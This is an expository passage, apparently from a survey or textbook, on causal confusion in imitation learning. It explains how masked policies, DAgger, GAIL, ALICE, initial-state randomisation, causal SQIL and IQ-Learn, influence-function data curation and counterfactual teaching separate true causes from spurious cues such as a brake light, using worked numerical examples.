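Neither algorithm explicitly models causes, but a policy's mistakes can produce the evidence that the demonstrations lack. In the recordings of the driver who brakes for 50 frames in every thousand, only one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian with the brake light off. When a policy that follows the light drives, it never brakes, so the light is off in all 50 frames with a pedestrian, and the driver labels each of them "brake".

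This helps even the weak network from the earlier example, which must follow either its pedestrian detector or the light. The table gives the share of frames in which each rule disagrees with the driver.

| Frames collected while driving | Follow the detector | Follow the light |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 1% | 0.2% |
| The policy that follows the light | 1% | 5% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 1% | 2.6% |

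Cloning picks the light, but after one round of labels on its own driving, the learner switches to the detector.

The switch happens because the light depends on the learner's actions. If a sensor turned the light on whenever there was a hazard, as in the warning-lamp model, the two would still occur together in the learner's own driving. The labels could not show whether the driver watches the light or the hazard, although this would do no harm as long as the sensor worked. The problem is more serious for the robot arms that chose objects by colour. If they practised only in scenes without look-alikes, none of the labels DAgger collected would contradict the colour rule.

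DAgger also has the driver label every frame, including the 950 of the thousand above that show a clear road with the light off, where both rules give the same answer. It returns a policy that fits those labels without forming or testing any hypothesis about the light, so finding out whether the policy still uses the light requires a separate test. De Haan and colleagues instead train policies for different possible sets of causes and query the expert where those policies disagree, which took far fewer queries than DAgger in two control tasks.

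## Targeted interventions that choose between causal hypotheses

De Haan and colleagues start from a list of possible causal explanations and collect only evidence that can distinguish between them. Each of the $n$ features in the learner's input either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ candidate sets of causes. They call each set a graph because it specifies which features have arrows to the action. Two features, the hazard and the brake light, give four graphs. Hopper's 14 features give 16,384, and an image summarised in 30 numbers gives more than a billion.

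### One network for every set of causes

Training a separate policy for each graph would take too long, so a single network plays all of them. A graph becomes a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones in which $G_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ counts as a cause. The policy for that graph is

$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi([x \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and so sets every feature outside the candidate set to zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives the mask itself. Without it, a zero for the brake light could mean either that the light is off or that the mask hides it. Training draws masks uniformly at random and minimises the usual cloning loss, averaged over the masks.

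Dropout also hides random inputs during training, but here each mask represents a causal hypothesis, and the learner eventually acts with one chosen mask. If that mask excludes the brake light, the policy can't respond to the light.

The random masks are most useful when the demonstrations don't identify the causes. If the hazard and the light always match in the recordings, an ordinary clone that sees both could learn any rule that fits. The masked network has to learn "brake if $H$" for the mask that keeps only the hazard, and "brake if $L$" for the mask that keeps only the light. This gives a working policy for each hypothesis before anyone knows which is right.

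### Querying the expert where the policies disagree

In expert-query mode, the learner first runs some episodes, drawing a new mask at the start of each. It then scores every state $x$ it visited by how much the policies disagree there:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_G(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid x))\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_G[\pi_G(a \mid x)].$$

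The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. The expert gives the right action for the states with the highest scores, and the learner looks for the mask whose policy best predicts these actions.

Take just the two policies "brake if $H$" and "brake if $L$", with equal weight. Where the hazard and the light agree, both policies choose the same action, so each equals the mixture and $D = 0$. Where they differ, one policy brakes for certain, the other certainly doesn't, and the mixture brakes with probability one half. Then

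$$D = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{1/2} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{1/2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

This is exactly one bit, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely hypotheses. In general, $D(x)$ is the mutual information between the mask and the action, which is the average amount one answer would reveal about the mask if the expert behaved like one of the candidate policies.

In the 100 steps of driving with one hazard, 98 have a score of zero. When "brake if $L$" controls the car, the light stays off throughout the hazard, so 50 out of 100 steps have the maximum score. If the driver's answers are wrong 5% of the time, two correct answers about such steps favour $H$ by 361 to 1, as much as the whole recording does.

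The score is less clear-cut once the mixture includes the other two masks. If the policy with neither feature brakes half the time and the policy with both follows the hazard, the score is 0.49 where the hazard and the light differ and 0.20 where they agree. The ranking is still right, but part of every score now comes from the policy that uses neither feature.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by de Haan and colleagues asked what the disagreement score captures, and whether the wrong policies might all agree. They might, for example, if the recordings contain no level crossings. Every candidate policy could then drive straight across one, and the disagreement score there would be zero. DAgger would catch the mistake, because the expert labels every state it visits.

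### Searching the masks with a linear model

With a billion masks, the learner can't evaluate each one against the expert's answers. De Haan and colleagues assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else the mask keeps:

$$\text{score}(G) \approx b + \sum_i w_i G_i, \qquad p(G_i = 1) = \sigma(w_i/\tau).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the search favours masks that have done well so far. The learner draws a mask from $p$, measures how well its policy predicts the expert's answers, refits the weights by linear regression, and repeats. At the end it keeps the features with positive weights. (The published pseudocode feeds the prediction loss into the regression as it stands, which would select the worst mask. The loss needs a minus sign.)

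The expert's answers only select a mask and never retrain the network, which helps explain why the method needs so few of them. When the previous action is included, MountainCar has three features and therefore eight masks, and choosing one of eight takes three bits. DAgger needs many more labels because it uses them to teach the policy what to do in unfamiliar states. However, selecting a mask cannot correct an error that every masked policy makes, such as taking a certain bend too wide.

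### Using the reward instead of the expert

Policy-execution mode is for cases where the expert is no longer available. The learner draws a mask, runs its policy for one episode, records only the total reward, and refits the same linear model to the rewards.

The 100 steps of driving show how the regression leads to a decision. Suppose each wrong step lowers the score by one point, and the network, when given both features, has learned to brake only if both are on.

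| Features the mask keeps | What the car does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brakes at random half the time | −50 on average |
| Hazard | Brakes for the hazard | 0 |
| Light | Never brakes | −50 |
| Hazard and light | Never brakes | −50 |

When each mask is used for the same number of episodes, a feature's weight is the average reward when the mask includes it minus the average reward when the mask excludes it. This is $-25 - (-50) = 25$ for the hazard and $-50 - (-25) = -25$ for the light, so the learner keeps the hazard and drops the light.

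The experiment involved no expert queries, but it required a score for each drive, which pure imitation does not have. A learner that can measure its reward could also use ordinary reinforcement learning, but choosing among ready-made policies with the masks takes far fewer episodes than learning to drive by trial and error.

The reward also can't distinguish the driver's own rule from one that works equally well, such as following the crossing signal that always turns red for pedestrians.

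### The experiments of 2019

De Haan and colleagues tested both modes on the tasks where they had shown that seeing the previous action harmed cloning. In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution needed only tens of episodes to perform nearly as well as policies that had never seen the previous action. It also found the right mask, which kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. It needed about 1,500 episodes to match this performance on Hopper, though the comparison is somewhat unequal because GAIL, unlike policy execution, receives no rewards.

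Expert queries also identified the right mask in both tasks, although they closed only part of the performance gap. DAgger did worse with the same number of queries, and needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. GAIL, which used 1,500 episodes, outperformed the expert-query mode on Hopper.

For the Atari games, the researchers first had to turn images into features. They used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that encourages each number to describe a separate aspect of the image. They chose the smallest size whose reconstructions still looked good, which was 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Building the policy on these numbers lowered performance somewhat, so the baseline was a policy that also used β-VAE features but did not see the previous action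 on the screen. Policy execution closed the gap to this baseline in Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it in Enduro.

One test of what the method had learned in Pong replaced all the supposed nuisance features with random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable. Doing the same with a random mask of equal size changed the ball and paddles a great deal.

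Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. The researchers attribute this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. In Pong, for instance, a paddle movement probably matters little while the ball is travelling away, but a disagreement then counts as much as one that loses the point. AggreVaTe addresses this problem with cost estimates.

The MountainCar results from these experiments are weaker evidence that interventions are necessary than they were in 2019, because later work found that plain cloning can handle the task. Policy execution reached an average return of −137 with 30 episodes, while Spencer and colleagues later reported −105.4 for plain cloning with the previous action included in the input. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the demonstrations and training differed. One of the paper's original reviewers had already wondered whether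 the simplest lesson was to leave previous actions out of the input.

### Features that a mask can separate

A mask can remove a nuisance variable only if some feature contains the nuisance and nothing else that matters. In response to another reviewer's question, de Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to test what happens when the features are not separate. They applied a fixed random rotation to the three-number state, so that each number mixed the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. The rotation loses no information, but no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of the position and velocity.

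| Mode | Separate features | Blended features |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries, 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

Higher returns are better, so blending hurt both modes, and it hurt expert queries more. The paper gives no spread for these averages, so the difference of 8 in particular may not mean much. Still, the results go in the direction the argument predicts, and camera images are blended far more thoroughly than three rotated numbers.

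The linear model also assumes that a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features the mask keeps. De Haan and colleagues justify this by noting that the search ends with a single mask, and a distribution concentrated on one mask is always independent across features. This justifies the form of the final answer but not the search that leads to it. Suppose a policy succeeds only if it has ten particular features at once. A random mask keeps all ten with probability 1 in 1,024, so 50 random masks would include a good one only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, every policy fails and the regression has no information about which features matter.

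The true causes must also be among the inputs. Kaddour and colleagues define the problem as one in which the learner observes everything the expert observes and lacks only the causal diagram. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* also describes the problem as spurious correlation without explicit hidden confounders, but notes that different kinds of confounding often occur together in practice. If the camera can't see the pedestrian, every mask is wrong and the search returns the least bad one. The expert's answers could reveal such a failure. If even the best mask predicts them poorly, either an input is missing or the network has learned the wrong response to the inputs it has.

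### Is labelling a visited state an intervention?

Strictly speaking, an intervention on the state sets its features regardless of what happened before, and neither mode does that. When "brake if $L$" controls the car, the light is off because the car hasn't braked, so the light still depends on the past. The learner has intervened on its own actions, and the state follows from them. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, points out more generally that an agent's available actions typically don't include any of the form "intervene on X". In one of his simulations, an agent learned which of its movements would press the button that opened a door after watching another object press the buttons, but this took about 200,000 trials.

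An expert's answer to a query is the same whether the state arose on its own or was set by an intervention, provided the past affects the answer only through the current state. In that case, $p(a \mid x) = p(a \mid do(x))$ in every state that can occur. A driver who sees a pedestrian will answer "brake" whether the brake light is off because a bad policy failed to brake or because a mechanic disconnected it. Rollouts are useful because they produce combinations of state variables that the demonstrations lack.

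The equality fails if the expert relies on something outside the state, such as a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. A reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper also doubted that people could reliably answer a hypothetical question about a state shown out of context, and thought that physically placing them in a chosen state would be hard even where it was safe.

Some combinations of observations never occur, no matter who is driving. In the warning-lamp model, a sensor turns the light on for every hazard, so no mask will ever lead to a hazard with the light off. The two policies would disagree completely in that state, but the algorithm scores only states that the learner has visited. Finding out what the driver watches would require an intervention in the strict sense, either covering the lamp or editing the image before showing it to the driver.

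### Later work and attempts to scale up

Random masks produce informative states only by chance, which may not happen often enough. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, describe a state that the agent reaches only by choosing correctly between two actions $n$ times in a row. A random policy gets there with a probability of roughly $1/2^n$, so they train an agent to seek out such states. Although they want to model the environment rather than an expert, the same idea could apply to imitation.

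The method starts with a linear model that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier. If the model has an arrow from one feature to another, the agent earns a reward for maximizing the supposed cause while minimizing the supposed effect. If the agent succeeds, its data contradict the arrow, and the researchers refit the model. In a small grid world with keys, chests and a lamp, this gave better causal models than data from a random policy or from a policy trained on the game's own reward. The features were designed by hand, so the method did not have to separate them.

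*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports an independent reimplementation of de Haan and colleagues' method, tested on images from 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. The public code covered only MountainCar, so the team rebuilt the rest. At first, policies based on the β-VAE's features predicted the expert's actions no better than chance, so the team had to train the β-VAE to predict actions as well. Without any interaction, the masked policy averaged 71.7% of human performance, slightly below plain cloning at 73.2%. Allowing 100 episodes of policy execution on six of the games improved the results only slightly.

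The same study proposes a rival method, which hides whole objects at random during training and averaged 105.6% without any interaction, so its reimplementation of the original method is not a neutral test. The reimplementation also used different demonstrations and inputs. Still, it suggests that the success in Pong depended on details that don't carry over easily.

The largest policy in this line of work, Causal-ACT, has about 84 million parameters and controls a simulated two-armed robot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, built it by combining masks and policy execution with ACT, the method that predicts short sequences of actions. The robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The demonstrations also included six irrelevant cubes, always with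 the same colours and in the same places, which were absent from the test scenes.

| Policy | Successful transfers without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, mask chosen from 50 episodes | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, all features visible | 2% |
| ACT, demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varying places | 91% |

Choosing the mask clearly helped, but the method probably didn't find the causes of the expert's actions. The mask covers $512 \times 15 \times 20 = 153{,}600$ image features, and 50 rewards can't determine that many weights. A random mask already doubled the success rate, so much of the gain came from training with masks rather than from the search. The result with all features visible is probably an artefact of the same training. A random mask of this size hides almost exactly half the features, so the network was never trained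 on anything close to a full set.

The test is also an odd example of causal confusion. Cubes that never change can't be correlated with the arm's movements, so ACT failed because it had never seen the scene without them. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the 50 episodes included the extra cubes. If they did, a policy that depended on the cubes would still have earned high rewards, and if they didn't, the search had access to the test conditions while plain ACT did not.

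Chen and colleagues dispute that the features need to be separate. They correctly prove that the function from the causes to the action is unique even if the features influence one another, but they take the set of causes as given. A mask can keep either a pedestrian or a traffic signal and drop the other, even if the pedestrian influences the signal. The rotated MountainCar state is different because each number mixes all the original variables, so a mask cannot separate them.

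Neither Volodin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues query an expert. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also concentrate on disagreement, but in data that already exist. They train several networks to estimate the value of each action, and train more often on the recorded steps where their estimates differ most. In three simulated tasks, including a grid world with traffic lights, this reduced causal confusion with far fewer training samples than drawing steps uniformly. In the 100 steps of driving, such a method might pick out the two steps where the hazard and the light differ. If the recording contained no such steps, the learner would need either a new answer from the driver or a drive of its own.

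## Acting in the environment without asking the expert

A learner can still drive the car, or a simulated copy of it, when the expert is no longer available. Policy-execution mode needs a score for every drive, but several other methods need only the recordings and a car or simulator to practise in. These methods compare the situations the learner encounters with those the expert encountered. Another approach varies where the recordings begin.

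### Randomising the starting state

An experimenter can often choose a car's starting state, though setting its state mid-journey is rarely practical. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the choice of starting state to find features that a policy can safely ignore. They distinguish the state (the physical quantities that determine what happens next) from the features the learner extracts from its camera images. The experimenter draws the starting state at random, and the expert demonstrates from there.

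The algorithm treats a feature as a potential cause of the expert's actions if some variable in the starting state is statistically dependent on both that feature in the first image and an action in the first few steps. It masks all the other features and then clones the expert as usual. The reasoning is that if the expert responds to a feature that reflects the state, changing the state changes the feature and, through it, the action, so both dependences should appear in the data.

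Suppose each recording of the driver starts with a pedestrian at a random distance. The brake light in the first frame shows whether someone pressed the pedal just before the recording began, which doesn't depend on that distance. No variable in the starting state predicts the light, so the algorithm masks it. The pedestrian's distance predicts both the image and the braking, so the algorithm keeps that feature. In ordinary recordings the test would probably keep the light too, because a driver with a pedestrian ahead has often been braking already.

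Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost never masks a feature the expert responds to, provided the random starting states cover the whole state space. They also prove that randomising never undoes a correct mask and is sometimes necessary for one. The proofs make several assumptions:

- The causal graph is the same at every time step.
- The expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state.
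- The expert reacts within the few steps that the test examines.
- The original causal model is faithful, and its probability distributions are continuous with bounded density.

Taken literally, the last assumption excludes deterministic simulators, including the ones in the paper's experiments. The test is also applied to one state variable at a time, so it could miss inputs that matter only in combination. If two lamps are each on half the time, independently, and the driver brakes when exactly one is on, neither lamp alone helps predict the braking.

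The guarantee only rules out masking something that should be kept, so an algorithm that masked nothing would also satisfy it. In the warning-lamp model, where a sensor turns the lamp on for every hazard, the starting state influences both the lamp and the braking, so the test would keep the lamp even if the driver never looked at it.

The experiments used two simulated tasks that displayed the expert's previous action in a corner of the image. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the colour of a square showed the last force on the cart. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques. A β-VAE turned the images into features. In both tasks the masked policy did much better than plain cloning. In CartPole it did nearly as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the corner by hand. In Reacher a gap remained,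 which they attribute to features that mixed the dot with other parts of the image.

The method requires no expert queries, rewards or causal diagram. However, the expert must start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state, so existing recordings are suitable only if their starting states were random. The method took 1,000 demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher. Covering the whole state space with a real car would mean starting some demonstrations at speed just in front of a pedestrian.

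### Matching the expert's distribution

GAIL leaves the recordings as they are and compares them with the learner's own driving. A second network, the discriminator, receives pairs of state and action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the expert. The learner uses the discriminator's output as a reward and improves by reinforcement learning. The two networks train against each other on the objective

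$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))].$$

If $p_{\pi^*}(s,a)$ and $p_\pi(s,a)$ are the frequencies of a pair under the expert and the learner, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{p_{\pi^*}(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}.$$

It equals one half everywhere exactly when the frequencies match.

The table applies this to the driver who brakes in 50 of every 1,000 frames and to the policy that follows the brake light.

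| Pedestrian | Light | Action | Driver's frames | Policy's frames | Best $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | On | Brake | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Ahead | Off | Brake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ahead | Off | No braking | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| None | On | No braking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | Off | No braking | 949 | 950 | 0.50 |

This policy's cloning loss reflects two errors in a thousand frames. The discriminator detects all 50 frames in which the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the policy brakes in one of those situations while exploring, it receives a high reward, so it can learn to brake without a new label from the driver.

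Matching does not help if the discriminator's inputs, like the policy's, leave out the pedestrian. A policy could brake in random bursts unrelated to pedestrians, but with the same probability as the driver for each state of the light. It would then produce the same frequencies of light and action as the driver, so the best discriminator would output one half for every input.

### When a simulator can replace the expert

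Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes based on how good the learner's policy class is and how much the expert's recordings cover.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data the error goes to zero and plain cloning is sufficient. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert visited every state the learner will visit, even if only rarely. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the policy exactly and will also reach states the expert never visited.

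The dividing line between the Goldilocks and hard regimes is the density ratio. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the learner spends in state $s$, and $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ the expert's share. The Goldilocks regime requires a finite number $C$ such that $d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s) \le C$ for every state. An error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can then be at most $C\epsilon$ on the learner's. Putting $C\epsilon$ into the linear bound from the analysis of DAgger, and keeping the quadratic bound as an alternative, gives a bound for behavioural cloning:

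$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon).$$

In the 100 steps of driving with one hazard, a car following the rule "brake if the light is on" meets a hazard with the light off in 50 steps, compared with one step in the recording, so $C = 50$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $u = 1$, the bound on the extra cost is $\min(100, 200) = 100$. The actual extra cost is 50, because only one of the two situations that the rule gets wrong occurs.

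Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE ("aggregate losses to imitate cached experts") to remove the factor $C$. The simplest version repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Compare these with the states in the demonstrations to estimate the density ratio $\hat r(s)$.
3. Multiply the cloning loss on each demonstrated state by $\hat r(s)$, and add these weighted losses to those from earlier rounds.
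4. Train the next policy on the total.

The algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation. The extra cost is at most $Tu(\epsilon+\delta)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\delta$ is the error in the estimated ratios.

The learner whose network is too weak to recognise pedestrians reliably has a detector that is wrong in 1% of frames. The light is wrong in only 0.2%, so plain cloning follows the light. When driving, that policy encounters pedestrians with the light off 50 times as often as the driver did, so ALICE gives the one recorded frame of this kind a weight of 50. It gives frames with the light on a weight of zero and the rest a weight of about one. With these weights, the error of following the light rises to 5%, so the learner switches to its detector. DAgger produces the same switch but needs new labels from the driver.

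A single frame in a thousand now carries 5% of the total weight, so a mistake by the driver in that frame could mislead the learner. Spencer and colleagues suggest limiting extreme weights by raising the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1. But with a power of one half, the frame's weight falls to about 7 and the error of following the light falls to about 0.7%, so the learner goes back to following the light.

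The paper reports no experiments with ALICE, so Spencer and colleagues' guess that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice remains unconfirmed. Cloning already performed so well on the benchmarks that it left little room for improvement, and they call for harder ones.

In the hard regime, weighting cannot help because it cannot create missing frames. If the expert never drove onto the verge, no demonstrated frame shows it. Two drivers could leave identical recordings and still steer in opposite directions once on the verge. A simulator shows the learner that it will end up on the verge, but not what the expert would do there. Spencer and colleagues conclude that high performance in this regime requires an interactive expert.

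That conclusion doesn't hold in general, even by their own analysis. Another loss in their framework comes from an earlier algorithm called FAIL, which compares the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's. An adversary looks for a function of the next state whose average differs most between the two, and the policy learns to remove the difference. FAIL's guarantee requires that the learner can return to the expert's distribution of states in one step from any state, but it doesn't require a bounded density ratio. In a simulator, a policy can sometimes learn by trial and error to steer a car from the verge back to the road, without being shown how the driver would do it.

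The need for an expert is clearer when recovery takes longer. Spencer and colleagues describe a task in which recovery takes $k$ steps. The error of both cloning and ALICE can grow with $T^2\epsilon$, while DAgger's grows with $kT\epsilon$. If recovery is impossible, DAgger can do as badly as cloning.

### Correct inputs and long mazes

Weighting the demonstrations assumes that the expert's most common action for each observation is the right one to copy. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* gives a one-step example in which this is false. At a junction, an exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blew a quarter of the time during the recordings, so the routes were equally good. The expert took whichever route it was facing, which was the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The imitator doesn't know which way it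 is facing, but it has a compass that is right in calm weather and reversed in wind.

The compass helps predict the expert's choice, so a clone follows it and succeeds 68.8% of the time, not far below the expert's 75%. If the wind then blows three quarters of the time, the clone's success rate drops to 39.6% and the expert's to 58.3%. An imitator that ignores the compass and always takes the more common sheltered route still succeeds 75% of the time.

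The recordings contain every combination of compass reading and action, and the task has only one step, so errors cannot build up. Weighting each observation, as ALICE does, changes nothing, because the expert's most common action for each compass reading stays the same. Matching the joint distribution of observations and actions would reproduce the expert's action frequencies for each compass reading, and a policy with those frequencies succeeds only 51.7% of the time in the stronger wind. The imitator has to drop the compass from its inputs, which it can determine from the backdoor conditions if it has a causal diagram.

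Ordinary errors can build up even when a policy uses the right inputs. In the paper's larger experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" or a humanoid moves through a maze with hidden wind or tremors that disturb a sensor. Causal cloning leaves that sensor out, but its success rate still fell from 88.9% of the expert's in the medium ant maze to 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. In the large ant maze, it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places not shown in the demonstrations and failed to recover.

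To deal with the drift, the paper combines the same choice of inputs with two methods that learn from practice. Causal SQIL gives each demonstration step a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps a reward of 0, then applies reinforcement learning to equal numbers of both. It doesn't use the task's real reward. If the learner drives exactly like the expert, a step on the expert's route has an average reward of one half. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, being on the route is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, ignoring the method's bonus for varied actions. A place ten steps away from the route is worth about 45, and a place from which the learner never returns is worth nothing. This gives the learner an incentive to return to the route after a mistake, which a clone lacks.

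Causal IQ-Learn doesn't assign fixed rewards. It learns a value $Q(z,a)$ for each action, given the chosen inputs $z$, and works out the reward that these values imply:

$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma V(z'),$$

where $V(z')$ is the value of the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's steps and penalises large implied rewards overall. Both methods can reuse old practice data, whereas GAIL needs fresh drives each time the policy changes.

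The table gives the success rates when every imitator used the inputs chosen from the diagram.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

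The two new methods did best in the first three mazes. Longer episodes don't fully explain the decline of causal cloning, since the robot's body also changes across the mazes. In the large humanoid maze, cloning matched the expert, but the expert rarely succeeded there. Causal GAIL had a different problem in long mazes, where it has to reach the later parts of the route by chance before the discriminator can give it useful feedback on them. In the large ant maze, it learned to navigate only about the first two thirds of the route.

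When the researchers left the disturbed sensor among the inputs, all four methods scored 0% in both ant mazes once the wind changed. Returns during practice did not reveal this problem. While the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the versions with the sensor earned nearly the same returns as those without it, and sometimes slightly more.

One drive is enough to expose the problem in the brake-light case, because the light depends on the learner's own braking. The compass error depends on the wind, which the learner can't influence, so practice exposes it only if somebody also varies the wind.

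The researchers also varied how strongly the wind disturbed the compass in the medium ant maze. With the compass among the inputs, SQIL and IQ-Learn succeeded about 80% of the time at 15% of the full strength and never at 50%. Cloning still succeeded 30.6% of the time at 50%, and GAIL 38.4% of the time at 85%. The researchers suggest that GAIL tolerated the most disturbance because it compares whole patterns of behaviour under its own policy instead of fitting the expert's response to each observation directly. But GAIL also had up to 10 million steps of practice, against 2 million for SQIL and IQ-Learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

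All the causal versions require a known causal diagram. The researchers built the environments, so they knew that the compass was an effect of the wind and not a cause of anything. An engineer with a real robot would have to know the causes and effects of every sensor reading. Even with the correct diagram, the ant maze doesn't meet the strict condition for matching the expert, because the expert sees the ant's orientation and the imitator doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the high success rates observed there in experiments.

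### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Practice can also help to decide which demonstrations to discard. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* does this with a method called CUPID, which traces a policy's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the policy each time. In the standard form, if $w_i$ is the weight of demonstration $i$ and $\ell_i$ its training loss, then

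$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} \approx -\,\nabla_\theta J^{\top} K^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Rollouts provide an estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the expected cost. A demonstration with a positive value makes the policy worse, so the engineer can remove it and train again.

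In the dissertation's bookshelf task, a background colour usually accompanied one way of pulling out a book. A robot might learn to use that movement whenever it sees the colour, and fail when the books require a different one. The demonstrations that most increased the probability of the failed movement will tend to be those that paired it with the colour. Removing some of them weakens the correlation between the colour and the movement in the training data.

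CUPID can change what the policy learns to do in a given view by keeping one demonstration and dropping another that starts from the same view but continues with a different movement. ALICE's weights can't do this because they depend only on the state of a demonstrated step, so they don't change which action is most common in that state.

Like policy-execution mode, the method needs someone or something to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The test scenes must also include cases where the colour is misleading, or the robot will succeed for the wrong reason and no demonstration will look harmful. If the colour appears with the movement in every demonstration and never with any other movement, removing demonstrations cannot separate the two, and the engineer has to record new ones.

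## Experts who know something the learner cannot see

An expert's actions are harder to learn from when they depend on a fact that the learner can't observe. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues study this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using a game with a single decision. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

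Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. A model fitted to the recordings correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. Suppose the learner imitates the expert by drawing a box from this prediction, and the draw gives box 1. If the model treats that choice like any other choice in the recordings, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{1 \cdot \frac12}{1 \cdot \frac12 + 0 \cdot \frac12} = 1.$$

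The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if the draw had gone the other way. It treats its own random choice as evidence of what an expert knew, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from $\theta$ to $a$, and then

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = P(\theta{=}1) = \tfrac12.$$

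If the box contains the frog, the second calculation gives the correct answer, that the prize is in the other box. The first calculation gives no answer, because nobody in the recordings finds a frog. A learner can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

The right calculation also depends on the causal graph. If a host secretly put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the recordings would be identical, but the player would be justified in being certain that the chosen box held the prize.

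The problem disappears if the learner can see $\theta$, and is small if the other observations reveal nearly everything about $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues suggest that it may matter for language models, because their earlier sentences become part of the text they continue. In an invented example, a fast-food assistant wrongly offers cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Its first answer was a guess, but the model treats it as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

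### Counterfactual teaching

An expert who is available during training can prevent self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure called counterfactual teaching for tasks with many decisions. Each training episode works as follows.

1. Draw the hidden fact $\theta$ and reveal it only to the expert.
2. The learner predicts the expert's next action from the history $h_t$ of earlier actions and observations. It then draws its own action from this prediction and carries it out.
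3. The expert reveals what they would have done. The learner's loss is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to that action. The expert's action has no effect on the episode and doesn't enter the history.
4. The environment responds. The learner's action and the response join the history, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The teaching is "counterfactual" because the loss depends on an action that nobody took.

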